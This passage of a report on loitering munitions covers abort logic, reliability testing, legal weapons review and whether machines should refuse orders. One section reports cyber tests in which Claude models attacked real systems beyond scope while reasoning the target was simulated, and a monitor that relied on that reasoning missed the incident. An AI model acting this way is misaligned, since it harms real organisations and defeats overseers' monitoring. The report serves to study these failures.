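This reaches 1 per cent after about nine and a half minutes, so with a threshold of 0.99 the munition could still attack up to that long after the operator's last look. Under the stricter threshold of about 0.999 that applies this early in the mission, it could attack for only about one minute after that look.

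One minute is too short to be worth much, especially since the 1 per cent figure is a guess. The better fallback is for the machine to break off after 10 seconds of silence, return to where the link last worked and circle there for up to five minutes. If contact returns, the operator checks the radar again before the attack resumes.

If contact does not return, the munition flies to the empty disposal area the commander chose before launch. If that area is within 9 km of every point in the box, the flight takes at most three minutes, and the munition must keep enough battery for it. The battery also has to outlast the 30-minute permission, because a munition still searching when the permission expires has to make the same flight.

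Over the disposal area, the munition destroys itself if its camera shows that the ground is empty. This leaves an enemy only debris, with no live warhead. If the camera shows someone, or does not work, the munition disarms and comes down in the part of the area farthest from any road or building. A clearance team can search for it there much more easily than if it had come down at random. Testing has to establish how reliably the fuse destroys or disarms the munition.

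If a civilian appears 5 seconds before impact, the munition is 250 metres from the radar, and the software has to act alone because the operator needs 7 seconds to respond. The camera must detect the person for half a second. By then the munition is 225 metres from the radar and has 1.5 seconds left to turn away.

Self-destruction at that distance might spray the person with fragments, and the order forbids the munition from exploding near people. Disarming without turning would prevent the explosion but not the impact. A 15 kg munition would hit with about 19 kilojoules of energy, roughly as much as a one-tonne car at 22 km/h.

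The munition should therefore turn away and circle, as the people criterion requires. It should also disarm its fuse as it turns, so that if the turn fails, the munition crashes without exploding. The fuse must be rearmable so that the munition can make a second attempt. Rearming should require a separate command from the operator, much as a Reaper crew has to move two switches.

At 50 metres per second, a one-minute circuit is 3 km long and about 950 metres across. The commander should decide before launch which way the munition turns, because in one direction the circle may pass over the apartment building. Once the person has left, the operator can order another attack if the permission has not expired. If the link has failed in the meantime, the munition follows the lost-link fallback with its fuse still safe.

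## Testing the abort function and reviewing it for legality

A force should not rely on a rearmable fuse, a clear turning circle or a camera that detects people until they have been tested. Tests of the example munition must show that it breaks off when an abort criterion is met, continues when none is met, and completes its fallback action after breaking off.

Breaking off an attack and continuing one need separate trials. A munition that always broke off would pass every trial with a person beside the radar, and one that never did would pass every trial at an empty site. A combined score can hide either fault. If only 20 attacks in 1,000 are unlawful, as in the earlier example, a munition that never breaks off would still score 98 per cent.

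An abort trial can also test the fallback if the test team lets the munition complete it. The munition has to turn, circle on the correct side, make its fuse safe and, if the link stays down, reach the disposal area.

### How many trials it takes

Suppose the force wants evidence that the munition breaks off in at least 99 of every 100 cases in which it should. Call this proportion R. If the trials are independent, a munition with reliability R has a chance of Rⁿ of succeeding n times in a row. At 95 per cent confidence, the team wants that chance to be no more than 5 per cent, so that a munition no better than R would probably have failed at least once:

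Rⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) / ln(R)

The team rounds the result up to a whole number. The last column of the table gives the number of trials needed if the team accepts one failure.

| Reliability to show | Trials with no failures | Trials with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 29 | 46 |
| 0.99 | 299 | 473 |
| 0.999 | 2,995 | 4,742 |

The number of trials needed grows about tenfold with each extra nine of required reliability, such as from 99 to 99.9 per cent. Before testing starts, the team also has to decide how many failures it will accept. If it keeps adding trials until the results look good, its real confidence is below 95 per cent. If engineers change the software after a failure, the earlier trials tested a different version of the munition, so the count should start again.

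To have a good chance of passing, the munition must be much more reliable than the test requires it to demonstrate. If its true reliability is 0.99, it will complete 299 trials without a failure only about once in 20 attempts. If its true reliability is 0.999, it will do so about three times in four.

Abort trials cost less because the munition survives a successful abort and can be reused. It might make 20 approaches in a single flight, so 15 flights would provide 300 trials. Trials in which the munition should continue its attack destroy it, unless the team mounts its camera and computer on another aircraft that pulls up before impact. This setup tests the decision to continue but not the fins and fuse, which need separate trials.

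### How test ranges reach 0.999

The Range Commanders Council's *Flight Termination Systems Commonality Standard* (2025), also known as RCC 319, requires flight termination systems on US test ranges to have a reliability of 0.999 at 95 per cent confidence. These systems end the flight of a missile, rocket or drone that has become dangerous, for example by breaking it up or by moving its control surfaces so that it falls. Demonstrating that reliability through trials alone would take 2,995 trials without a failure, which few weapons programmes could afford. Builders instead satisfy the requirement by following the standard's design rules, testing the components thoroughly and checking the whole system before flight.

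An older federal rule on rocket launches (Code of Federal Regulations, 2011) required the same figure and explained how to calculate it. The analysis had to use a statistically valid model that accounted for the reliability of every subsystem and component, and for the effects of storage, transport and handling.

Such a model can replace thousands of trials when a system has redundant parts. Suppose a vehicle carries two termination units, either of which can end the flight, and each works 97 per cent of the time. If they fail independently, both will fail in 0.09 per cent of cases (0.03 × 0.03), so the pair has a reliability of 0.9991. Showing that this type of unit has a reliability of 0.97 takes only 99 trials without a failure.

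This benefit depends on the units failing independently, and many of the standard's rules are meant to ensure that they do. Each unit needs its own power source, cables and connectors, and builders should mount the units apart so that one accident cannot destroy both. A fault elsewhere in the vehicle must not disable the termination system. Builders also have to consider what happens if a single bit of memory flips, and an independent team has to verify the software. The builder must repeat that validation after any modification.

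The same approach suits several parts of the munition's abort function, including the clock, the radio and the fuse. RCC 319 also covers autonomous termination units, which use tracking data to end a flight without a human command, much as the munition aborts at the edge of its box.

The approach helps much less with the camera. Suppose the camera software notices a person 95 per cent of the time, the decision logic and the fins each work 99.9 per cent of the time, and the fallback works 99 per cent of the time. Multiplying these invented figures gives an overall reliability of about 94 per cent. Perfect logic, fins and fallback would raise it only to 95 per cent. A second identical camera would add little, because fog or a bush would probably block the view of both.

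A range also evacuates a hazard area, and a drone brought down by a termination system must fall inside it. If an accidental termination endangers nobody, the owner loses a vehicle, and RCC 319 lets the owner formally accept some of that risk. On a battlefield, the example munition has only the disposal area that its commander chose, where somebody may be standing, so its fallback needs to be tested as rigorously as its decision to stop.

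### Why similar trials count for less

The trial formula assumes that each trial is an independent sample of the conditions in which the force will use the munition. Twenty approaches on one afternoon share light, weather, ground and camera. If the camera picks up a dummy beside the radar on the first approach, it will probably do so on the other 19.

Suppose the team runs 300 trials, 30 at each of 10 sites, and the munition passes them all. If the site alone determined the result, these would be worth only 10 trials and would support a reliability of about 0.74. The truth usually lies somewhere between 10 and 300. Survey statisticians use an approximate correction:

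Effective trials = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the number of trials at each site, and ρ measures how closely results from one site resemble each other, from 0 (no more than results from different sites) to 1 (identical). If ρ is 0.2, the 300 trials count as about 44 independent trials and support a reliability of about 0.93. Thirty more approaches at an eleventh site would add more evidence than 30 at a site the team has already used.

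*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) describes how this problem can arise even when developers have trained the software on varied data. If they then test and adjust a weapon only in temperate Europe, each round of adjustment fits the software more closely to the test site, and the weapon may perform worse in the tropics or East Asia even though its training included those landscapes.

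Trials don't measure how the munition performs in conditions that the team left out. Suppose it detects people 99 per cent of the time by day and 50 per cent at night, and flies a tenth of its missions at night. Its overall detection rate is about 94 per cent, but trials held only by day would give about 99 per cent. Testing every combination of conditions soon becomes impractical. With three light levels, four kinds of weather and five kinds of ground, running 299 trials of each combination would require 17,940 trials.

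The force can instead test fewer combinations and use the munition only in those. If nobody has tested it over snow, for example, the commander should not send it over snow when people may be near the target.

### From simulation to a live opponent

A sensible programme starts with cheap tests that can cover many situations and ends with expensive ones that resemble combat. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) describes methods for each stage. The guidebook is advisory, so programmes can choose among the methods.

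A simulator can run thousands of dives overnight, varying when a person appears. In many of them, the person should appear close to the munition's 3.5-second limit, where a small software delay would turn a correct abort into a missed one. Because the simulator may not represent people realistically, the test team should use these runs to choose which test flights to make, then check whether the flight results match the simulated ones.

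Formal checking examines every situation that the decision logic can represent. Each of the munition's eight criteria can be met, not met or unknown, and the munition can be searching, diving, circling or flying to the disposal area. That makes 26,244 combinations (3⁸ × 4), and a computer can check them all. The check could prove that no combination allows a dive after the permission has expired, or that no override lifts more than the criterion it names. Other tools check for timing errors, such as an override that arrives at the same instant as the deadline.

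According to the guidebook, formal verification may not suit complex interactions with the physical world, so trials are still needed to measure how well the camera detects people.

Before flying the hardware, the team should also look for dangers that arise when every part works as designed. The guidebook recommends system-theoretic process analysis, which considers four ways in which a control action can be unsafe. For an abort, they are:

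- no abort when the munition needs one;
- an abort when there should be none;
- an abort that comes too early, too late or in the wrong order; and
- a turn that stops too soon or goes on too long.

The guidebook describes how experts applied this analysis to an uncrewed aircraft controlled by a neural network. The aircraft had already been through the mandatory safety processes, but the team found 50 more safety-critical issues and made 49 changes to the flight-test procedures. Some handovers between the software and the human operator were ambiguous, and the manoeuvre meant to make a handover safe may itself have been unsafe. An abort often includes a similar handover, because the munition breaks off and then waits for the operator.

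Hardware trials should include deliberate faults. The team can freeze the camera image, cut the link or corrupt a position reading, and check whether the munition takes the correct fallback. Technical scores are a poor substitute for these trials. CNAS (2025) notes that measures of a module's or system's performance may not correlate directly with how it performs in operations. A detector may score well on still images and then fail when the munition shakes in a dive.

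Finally, a team playing the enemy should try to make the munition fail, through both missed and false aborts. US policy requires weapons to work against adversaries who adapt. The trial formula does not apply here, because an opponent does not pick conditions at random. Even if the munition has passed 299 ordinary trials, the opposing team may find a deception that always works, and an enemy who knows of it can use it every time. The guidebook adds that the opposing team's assumptions may not match a real enemy's behaviour.

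Testing the abort function includes cyber testing, because an intruder who could change the abort settings could interfere with the function without deceiving the camera. Jamison (2026) reports in *War Department Issues Cyber Developmental Test & Evaluation Manual* that the Pentagon has issued a manual on such tests for all its systems.

The guidebook says testing should continue after a weapon enters service, because many of the most serious failures are also very rare. But combat records will reveal false aborts more reliably than missed ones. The munition can send back the image that triggered a false abort. If it fails to abort when it should, it is destroyed in the strike, and its software will have recorded nobody at the site. To count missed aborts, a force has to review the operator's video and investigate reports of civilian deaths.

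### What the X-62A flights show

The Pentagon's guidebook suggests moving new software from simulated physics to small, cheap drones, then to a more complex stand-in such as the X-62A, and finally to the operational aircraft. The X-62A is a modified F-16 that the US Air Force uses for experiments. Between December 2022 and September 2023, DARPA and the Air Force flew AI software on it 21 times. They announced in April 2024 that these flights included simulated dogfights against a crewed F-16.

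Safety pilots in the X-62A had a switch that turned the AI off, but they did not have to use it during the dogfights. This is encouraging evidence about how the software flew, but weak evidence about whether the pilots could have stopped it. Even if all 21 flights had passed without a problem, they would support a reliability of only about 0.87.

Engineers also changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical code over the series, so the flights did not repeatedly test the same software. Revising code during a test series is a good way to improve an aircraft, but it makes the aircraft's reliability hard to measure. A loitering munition is harder still to test because it cannot carry a safety pilot, so the team needs an independent means of ending the flight, such as the termination systems that RCC 319 describes.

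### The Pentagon's testers

The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation heads an independent Pentagon office that judges whether weapons work under realistic conditions. The office approves the operational test plans of major programmes and any others it oversees, but the armed services run most of the tests.

The Department of Defense's manual on AI and autonomy, *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), requires an independent set of test data that developers never see, to guard against their gradually fitting the software to its tests. The data must include unfamiliar examples as well as ones that resemble the training data. Testers must also consider whether the software changes when engineers compress it to run on different hardware, as they might for a small munition.

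The manual does not cover reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, or generative AI, the technology behind chatbots. The Pentagon intends to add both when methods for testing them mature. A munition that used either might still have to meet the general requirement for rigorous testing, but its testers would have less detailed instructions.

In May 2025, Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, about half its previous size. The office kept its statutory duties. The cut leaves fewer people outside the services to judge whether 299 trials in one desert were enough, though it may not reduce the number of trials, because the services run them. The Department of Defense's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), a companion guidebook from that February, calls for more work on emergent behaviour and on how far people trust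 the system, and both need experienced testers.

### When AI models misjudged what was real

Several cyber tests that came to light in 2026 raise a different problem. They involved general-purpose AI models, none of which controlled a weapon. The tests are still relevant because a future weapon might use similar models, and because the tested models had to decide whether to stop when their targets might be real.

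In September 2026, the AI company Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. The models' instructions described an exercise without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found that the models tended to disregard or misread evidence that they had reached the real internet.

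One model, Claude Mythos 5, repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that its surroundings were simulated. Anthropic replayed parts of the incident with clearer signs that they were real. The model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but its actions changed little, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

Another model did stop its attack when it concluded that the target was real. When Anthropic reran that model from points in the record, it continued attacking in most of the runs. A test team that saw only the original run might have recorded a dependable abort. One successful abort is weak evidence of reliability because the same software can behave differently each time.

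The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a separate incident in July 2026. UK AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, and the usual cyber safeguards were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) states that the incident caused no real-world harm. As of August, UK AISI was still unsure how far the model believed the situation was a fictional test.

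The institute's researchers then replayed the situation in simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) report in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that the model frequently attacked even in situations where it answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Its answers were therefore a poor guide to its behaviour. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

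Testers should therefore judge a weapon by what its software does. Suppose a future munition could answer questions, and correctly replied that it must not strike a radar while a family was beside it. That answer would show that the software could state the rule, but testers would need a trial with people, or convincing dummies, beside the radar to find out whether the munition turned away.

Test results are also hard to interpret when the software can tell it is being tested. In Anthropic's simulated replays, two newer models took harmful actions less often than Mythos 5, and only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. Anthropic is therefore cautious about applying the results to the real world. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation. That seems right for weapons too, since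 a munition that mistook a real village for a test range would be as dangerous as one that ignored the village.

One of Anthropic's monitoring tools missed the Mythos 5 incident because it relied on the model's reasoning, which described the environment as simulated. This is another reason to keep a munition's abort check separate from its guidance software. The check should examine the sensor data directly rather than rely on the software's explanation.

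Today's munitions mostly use narrower software that detects objects and does not reason in words about whether they are real. Although this software can fail to detect a person, it cannot detect one and then reason that the person isn't real.

### What a legal reviewer asks

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined the protocol, but Pentagon policy also requires legal reviews. For weapons that go through senior review, it calls for a preliminary legal review before formal development and a complete one before they enter service.

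Article 36 does not prescribe a review method or require states to publish their results, so outsiders rarely learn how reviewers treat abort functions. The reviewers' main task is to assess the weapon in its expected use. The commander and the commander's legal advisers must still decide whether a particular strike on a radar is lawful.

A reviewer should first establish how much the weapon's lawfulness depends on the abort function. A weak people detector may make little legal difference if the force will use the munition only against warships far from civilian traffic, but the detector matters much more if the munition will search near villages for 30 minutes. The earlier estimate of the detector's benefit assumed that it detects newly arrived civilians nine times in ten, and 29 independent trials without a failure are the minimum evidence for that rate.

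The table lists other questions that a reviewer could ask about the example munition.

| Question | Why it matters | Evidence to request |
|---|---|---|
| Which people and objects can the sensors recognise? | The law also protects people who show no emblem and make no signal | Trials with civilians, surrendering soldiers, medical vehicles and ordinary buildings |
| How often does the munition miss them? | The commander needs this to estimate civilian harm | Missed aborts in each tested condition, with the number of independent trials |
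| Until when can a person cancel the attack? | The duty to cancel depends partly on what is feasible | Delays measured over the real link, with ordinary operators |
| What happens if the link or a sensor fails? | The operator may be unable to respond to new facts | Trials with deliberate faults |
| Where does the munition go after breaking off? | The fallback can injure people too | Completed fallbacks, including failures of the fuse |
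| Who can change a threshold or override an abort? | A later change could remove the protection that the reviewer relied on | Access controls, training records and a log of changes |
| Do operators understand the limits? | They may trust the detector in conditions where it fails | Exercises in which the detector misses someone |

A good answer to one question cannot make up for a bad answer to another. For example, if the munition detects people well but its fuse often stays live after an abort, the reviewer has reason to forbid fallbacks over inhabited land.

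A reviewer can approve the munition with conditions. The approval could limit it to daylight, the types of ground used in the trials and a range of thresholds that the team has tested. It could also limit how long the munition may fly after the operator's last look at the target. Such conditions are useful only if they reach the commander, so they belong in the mission-planning software and the operator's training as well as the legal file.

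### When a change needs another review

Article 36 applies to a "new" weapon but does not define how much change makes an old weapon new. The ICRC's 2006 guide to weapons reviews covers weapons that a state modifies after an earlier review. US policy requires a legal review of modifications. It also requires another senior review if the algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from those covered by the earlier approval.

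None of these rules sets a cutoff for how many lines of code change or how much a threshold changes. A reasonable test is whether the change weakens the evidence behind the original approval. The next table applies this test to the example.

| Change | Further testing | Another legal review? |
|---|---|---|
| New software for detecting people | Repeat the trials of missed and false aborts | Yes, because the old results describe different software |
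| A higher score before the munition counts something as a person | Trials of missed aborts, if the value is outside the tested range | Yes, if it is outside the approved range |
| A lower score | Trials of false aborts and their fallbacks | Usually no |
| ROE widen the circle around the target from 50 to 100 metres | A check that the camera covers the wider circle | Usually no, if the other limits stay the same |
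| ROE allow a new type of target | Trials with that target and similar civilian objects | Yes |
| ROE remove the people criterion | New estimates of civilian harm | Yes, if the original approval relied on the criterion |
| Use over snow for the first time | Trials over snow | Yes, if the approval excluded snow or assumed other ground |
| A new fallback | A check of the whole decision logic, then flights | Yes, if it puts different people at risk |

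Rules of engagement can change within hours, while a weapons review may take much longer, so the original review should cover a range of settings. An operation's legal adviser can then check whether a new rule falls within that range without reopening the review. If it doesn't, the commander has to wait or use a different weapon.

Software updates create a harder conflict, between speed and testing. US policy requires autonomous weapons to be quick to reprogram, so that engineers can correct unintended behaviour, but it also requires testing after changes to confirm that critical safety features still work. A new state, such as a second kind of holding pattern, needs its own tests, and changes to how the weapon moves between states may require tests of the whole system. If the munition were updated monthly and needed 299 abort trials each time, it would need 3,588 trials a year.

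A separate abort check reduces this burden, although engineers still have to test that it works with each new version of the guidance software. They can also run the new version on sensor recordings from earlier flights, then make fewer new flights. If they use the same recordings every month, they will gradually fit the software to those recordings. The test team should withhold some recordings from the developers and add new ones regularly.

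Retraining a neural network needs particular care because, as the operational test manual notes, the same training data can produce different models on different runs. A retrained detector may therefore miss people whom the old one detected, even if nobody changed the data or the threshold.

The crew also needs to know that the munition carries the software version that passed. The two Golden Horde bombs that fell on their fail-safe location in 2020 had an improper software load. Before each launch, the launcher should compare the munition's software and thresholds with the approved list and not arm the munition if they do not match.

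## Deciding whether a machine may refuse orders

When an order still requires an attack, the software can obey or refuse. Soldiers sometimes face the same choice, and the law on when they may disobey is the usual starting point for deciding what a machine should do.

### When soldiers must disobey

Soldiers must obey lawful orders. In Britain, disobeying one can lead to ten years in prison, according to Grimal and Pollard's comparison of nine countries' rules. But Rule 154 on the ICRC's list of customary rules requires every combatant to disobey a "manifestly unlawful" order. Under Rule 155, soldiers who obey an unlawful order are criminally responsible if they knew the act was unlawful, or should have known because it was manifestly so.

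An order is manifestly unlawful if a person of ordinary understanding would recognise it at once as criminal. If a commander told the operator in the example to dive the munition into villagers queuing at a well, she would have to refuse. An order to strike the radar would probably not be manifestly unlawful just because she thought the estimate of civilian harm was a little low. The law does not expect soldiers to fully assess the legality of every order.

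Article 33 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, excuses a person who committed a crime on a superior's orders only if that person was legally obliged to obey and did not know the order was unlawful, and the order was not manifestly unlawful. The article treats orders to commit genocide or crimes against humanity as always manifestly unlawful, so the defence is useful mainly to people accused of war crimes.

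International law offers less protection to soldiers who refuse orders. A 1973 draft of Additional Protocol I would have protected anyone who refused an order to commit a grave breach of the Geneva Conventions, but the clause failed to win the two-thirds majority it needed. National law therefore largely determines what happens to a soldier who refuses.

In the United States, obeying orders is a defence unless the accused knew the orders were unlawful or a person of "ordinary sense and understanding" would have known. This gives little protection to soldiers who object to a war as a whole. In 2006 First Lieutenant Ehren Watada refused to deploy to Iraq because he believed the war was illegal. A military court did not let him argue this, ruling that sending troops abroad is a political question that courts cannot decide. He left the Army with an "other than honorable" discharge.

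German soldiers must not obey an order to commit a crime. German doctrine also accepts refusal if an order violates human dignity, is of no use to the service, or demands something the soldier cannot reasonably be expected to do. In 2005 Germany's Federal Administrative Court acquitted a major who had refused to work on a NATO computing project that might have supported the Iraq war. The court relied on his constitutional freedom of conscience and wrote that soldiers owe a "thinking" obedience.

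Both cases concerned the legality of a war, so they are a poor guide to a single strike on a radar. But they suggest two ways a machine could decide whether to refuse an order. It could refuse only plainly criminal orders, or it could also consider an order's purpose.

### Why these rules do not bind a machine

Like the duty to cancel an attack, the duty to disobey falls on people, not software. Its test would not fit software anyway, because a program has no "ordinary understanding" for a judge to measure. *Law, life, death, responsibility, and control* (Hughes, 2020) makes the general point that lawmakers wrote the current rules for humans to apply and obey. Designers therefore decide whether a munition refuses orders, and they may choose a stricter or looser standard than the one for soldiers.

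People who work with a machine that can refuse orders keep their own duties. Walker-Munro's *Autonomous systems, superior orders and manifest unlawfulness* examines the Australian rules, under which soldiers may presume that an order is lawful unless it is clearly illegal, but must seek clarification if it is ambiguous. If they can't get it, they must follow the law of armed conflict. Walker-Munro argues that this duty still applies when an order relies on information from an autonomous system, and that soldiers therefore need a way to check the information, for example against satellite images. An operator who obeyed an order to kill villagers could not excuse herself by saying she had expected the munition to refuse.

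Once some weapons are launched, nobody can refuse to carry out the attack. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes a swarm of ten autonomous drones that killed at least two soldiers near Bakhmut about two years earlier. "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead," a Ukrainian drone maker said of the selected area. The person who launched the swarm could have refused, but after launch nobody was choosing whether to attack each soldier, so only the software could have stopped an attack.

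### Grimal and Pollard's four stages

Grimal and Pollard's 2021 proposal, which they call "robot rules of engagement", is a sequence of checks on an order. Separate programs carry out the checks, each with a single task. They could run on the weapon itself or on a system that monitors the orders people give, and they work as follows:

1. **Authentication.** The machine checks that the order is authentic.
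2. **The main rules of IHL.** Three programs check distinction, proportionality and precautions, and keep checking as the situation changes.
3. **Wider law and doctrine.** The machine compares the order with other treaties, human rights law, military manuals and the ROE.
4. **Refusal or compliance.** If the order passes, the machine lets it proceed, repeating the checks if necessary. If the order fails at any stage, the machine refuses.

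Only the second and third stages can lead the machine to refuse an authenticated order. Grimal and Pollard distinguish three kinds of refusal:

- In a **passive refusal**, the machine tells the person who gave the order what it has found, and allows a similar order.
- In an **active refusal**, it rejects the order immediately but still allows similar ones.
- In a **preventative refusal**, it rejects the order and puts safeguards in place to stop similar orders.

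Passive and active refusal are hard to tell apart, because the commander can repeat the order after either. Grimal and Pollard elsewhere compare passive refusal to "a word of caution", so it is probably most useful to treat passive refusal as questioning an order and active refusal as rejecting it. Preventative refusal is much more drastic, because it stops the commander from repeating the order.

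### One order through the scheme

Suppose the example munition breaks off its attack in the fifteenth minute because its camera has detected four people beside the radar. The operator confirms that they are civilians. The commander studies the images and decides that the expected harm to them would not be excessive, because the radar threatens transport aircraft due in ten minutes. The munition is refusing an order if it still holds back after the commander sets aside the original order's rules against striking near people and orders the attack.

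| Stage | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Authentication | Does the order carry the commander's valid code? | Pass |
| Distinction | Do the radar signal and camera image match the selected target? | Pass |
| Proportionality | Is the expected civilian harm excessive compared with the value of protecting the aircraft? | Pass, using the commander's estimate of that value |
| Precautions | Is there a feasible way to reduce the harm? | Fail, because the people are walking away and the munition has time to wait |
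| Refusal | How should the munition respond? | Passive refusal: it reports the reason and keeps circling |

Walking at 1.4 metres per second, the four people are 84 metres farther away after a one-minute circuit. If the commander repeats the order, the order passes the second stage. The munition then checks the ROE and any other relevant rules, finds no conflict and attacks. It repeats its checks until the last 3 seconds.

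If the people had sat down beside the radar instead, waiting would not have helped, and the munition would not have refused the commander's order. A preventative refusal in the fifteenth minute could also have blocked that later order, even though the order might have been lawful.

The precautions check is fairly easy here because it compares the minute the people need with the ten minutes before the aircraft arrive. The proportionality check is weaker because it relies on the commander's own estimate. Grimal and Pollard believe that software can ultimately give both people and objects numerical values, though they admit this is controversial.

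This munition is also held to a stricter standard than the law sets for soldiers. An operator who received the same order might have no duty to disobey it, since failing to wait one minute is not obviously criminal. Grimal and Pollard accept this difference. They reject a machine that refuses only manifestly unlawful orders, because it would miss feasible ways to spare civilians. They also reject the German standard as too abstract to program, since it relies on human dignity, which nobody has defined precisely enough.

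### Should a machine reject lawful orders?

Grimal and Pollard would also have the machine reject orders that comply with IHL but stem from revenge or self-preservation.

Their four stages include no separate test of motive. In their example, the machine flags an order as possible revenge because it is legal but conflicts with the rules of engagement on certain targets. Rejecting that order is reasonable because the machine is enforcing the orders of someone more senior.

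An order that complies with both the law and the ROE is a harder case, because the machine would have to infer a bad motive to reject it. Such motives may be rare. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 of 1,000 such orders are acts of revenge, and that software detects nine of them but wrongly flags 5 per cent of the others. It would reject about 59 orders, about 50 of which had nothing to do with revenge. If bad motives are rare, a detector would have to be extremely accurate for most of its rejections to be correct.

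Even a correct guess about a commander's motive would not settle whether the machine should refuse. A commander who hates the radar's crew may order the same strike that a calm commander would, with the same risk to civilians. The commander's self-preservation is an even weaker reason to refuse. The law lets commanders consider the safety of their own forces, and an officer whose helicopter is within the radar's range has a good military reason to destroy the radar.

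Grimal and Pollard are more cautious in their most extreme scenario, in which a president orders a nuclear launch and communications then fail. They recommend a passive refusal if the machine suspects malice, because strategic decisions should stay with humans. In their conclusion, however, they say the machine should abort a launch if it finds "any" red flags. The earlier recommendation is easier to defend, because false alarms are certain and a machine that blocked launches might weaken deterrence. Grimal and Pollard would put the check as high up the chain of command as possible, because a launch order may reach several sites at once and one might refuse while another fires.

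The same caution makes sense for the munition. It could reject an order that breaks the rules of engagement, but a suspicious motive alone would justify at most a warning to a senior officer.

### The case for letting machines refuse

A soldier who refuses an order may face a court martial and be called a coward by comrades, and can't be sure that a court will agree the order was unlawful. Grimal and Pollard argue that software has no career or friends to lose, so it could apply the same standard every time. Holland Michel notes that Amnesty International objects to autonomous weapons partly because they cannot refuse an illegal order, which implies that weapons able to refuse one would be less objectionable.

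Many bad orders are honest mistakes. Scientific American's *Why Robots Must Learn to Tell Us “No”* argues that people should worry less about disobedient machines than about malicious owners and misunderstood commands. *Getting Robots to Say No*, an interview from the same magazine, adds that a person may give an order without knowing about a hazard that the machine can detect. A commander who orders a strike on a radar without having seen the family beside it would probably welcome the refusal.

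In Grimal and Pollard's best-known example, also a mistake, the US warship *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, killing all 290 people on board. They suggest that their checks might have detected the airliner's identification signal and stopped the launch. This is plausible because software can compare a signal with a list quickly and is not affected by stress. But the crew believed they were under attack and did not want to kill civilians, so the case is a stronger argument for machines that correct errors than for machines that resist criminal orders.

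### A barrier to rulers who turn on their own people

Refusal may matter most when the order is deliberate. A leader who wants to seize power or crush protests normally needs many soldiers to cooperate. In August 1991, members of the Soviet Union's elite Alpha unit declined to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed soon afterwards. *Stopping killer robots and other future threats* (Payne, 2015) quotes a warning from the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that tyrants could turn autonomous weapons on their own people "when human soldiers refused to obey".

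Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 paper for the research group Forethought, that advanced AI could let a very small group take over a country, because leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to them. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues propose a possible safeguard in *Law-Following AI*, also from 2025. They want designers to limit AI agents' loyalty to what the law allows, especially in government. Such an agent would refuse an illegal instruction even from the head of state.

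Shany and Shereshevsky make a related argument for a soldier's freedom to hold fire even when the law permits a shot. Their main example is George Orwell's account of an enemy soldier in the Spanish Civil War who ran along a trench holding up his trousers. Orwell did not shoot, partly because a man in that state no longer looked like a "Fascist". Autonomous weapons would remove this possibility for both the soldier who might hold fire and the person who hopes to be spared. Shany and Shereshevsky do not discuss coups or call for machines that refuse orders.

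Shany and Shereshevsky concede that machines able to hold back from lawful attacks would weaken their case. They see little sign that states plan to build any, and point out that programmers would still have written the restraint in advance. Their article is a better argument for leaving the decision to fire to people than for giving machines refusal authority, but it helps explain what a country would lose if it replaced its soldiers with obedient machines.

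A would-be dictator may also control the software that determines whether a machine refuses orders. Suppose a leader needs 100 crews to fire on a crowd, and each has a one-in-five chance of refusing. If they decide independently, about 20 will refuse, and the chance that all 100 obey is less than one in a billion. Real soldiers influence one another, so the true chance would be higher, but the leader still has to win over many people. If 100 machines run the same program, the leader has to change only that program.

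A machine's ability to refuse orders can protect a country only if no single leader can switch it off. Any change to the machine's rules could require the approval of several institutions, such as the military, the courts and the legislature. Arkin's ethical governor has a "two-key" lock on its legal prohibitions, but this would not help if the same leader held both keys.

The rules would also have to cover more than international humanitarian law (IHL), which may not apply to soldiers facing protesters. Human rights law allows lethal force in far fewer situations, and Grimal and Pollard include it in their third stage. A simple ban on attacks inside the country would be easier to program, but a country fighting an invasion could not accept it. Authentication would not settle a disputed succession, because the person holding the codes might not be the lawful president.

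### Whether prevention is compliance

Holland Michel accepts that refusal could prevent unlawful attacks but denies that it helps people to obey the law, because complying with the law means choosing to follow it. If the operator orders a strike on the family and the munition refuses, the family survives, but the operator has not chosen to spare them. Holland Michel calls the result "some third thing", neither quite compliance nor quite non-compliance. Designers who base refusal more closely on the law leave the operator less room to comply deliberately.

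The obvious reply is that the refusal saved the family, and the rules on targeting exist mainly to protect people like them. A soldier who knocked a comrade's rifle aside to stop an unlawful shot would deserve thanks, even though the comrade had not obeyed the law. The operator could still be blamed, because the munition can record the order and the Rome Statute covers people who order a crime that is either carried out or attempted. A court would still have to decide whether an order blocked by software led to an attempt.

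Holland Michel's argument is also weaker against passive refusals than against preventative ones. If the operator does not know about the family, a passive refusal gives her the information she needs to make a lawful choice, while a preventative refusal leaves her no choice.

Commanders who expect the machine to catch unlawful orders may stop checking for themselves, and then nobody will notice when the machine misses one. Shany and Shereshevsky review mixed evidence on how far people defer to AI. In one study of surveillance tasks, members of the public trusted highly trained people more than highly trained AI, but trusted lightly trained AI more than lightly trained people. Forces could guard against complacency by running exercises in which the software does not flag an order that the commander should reject.

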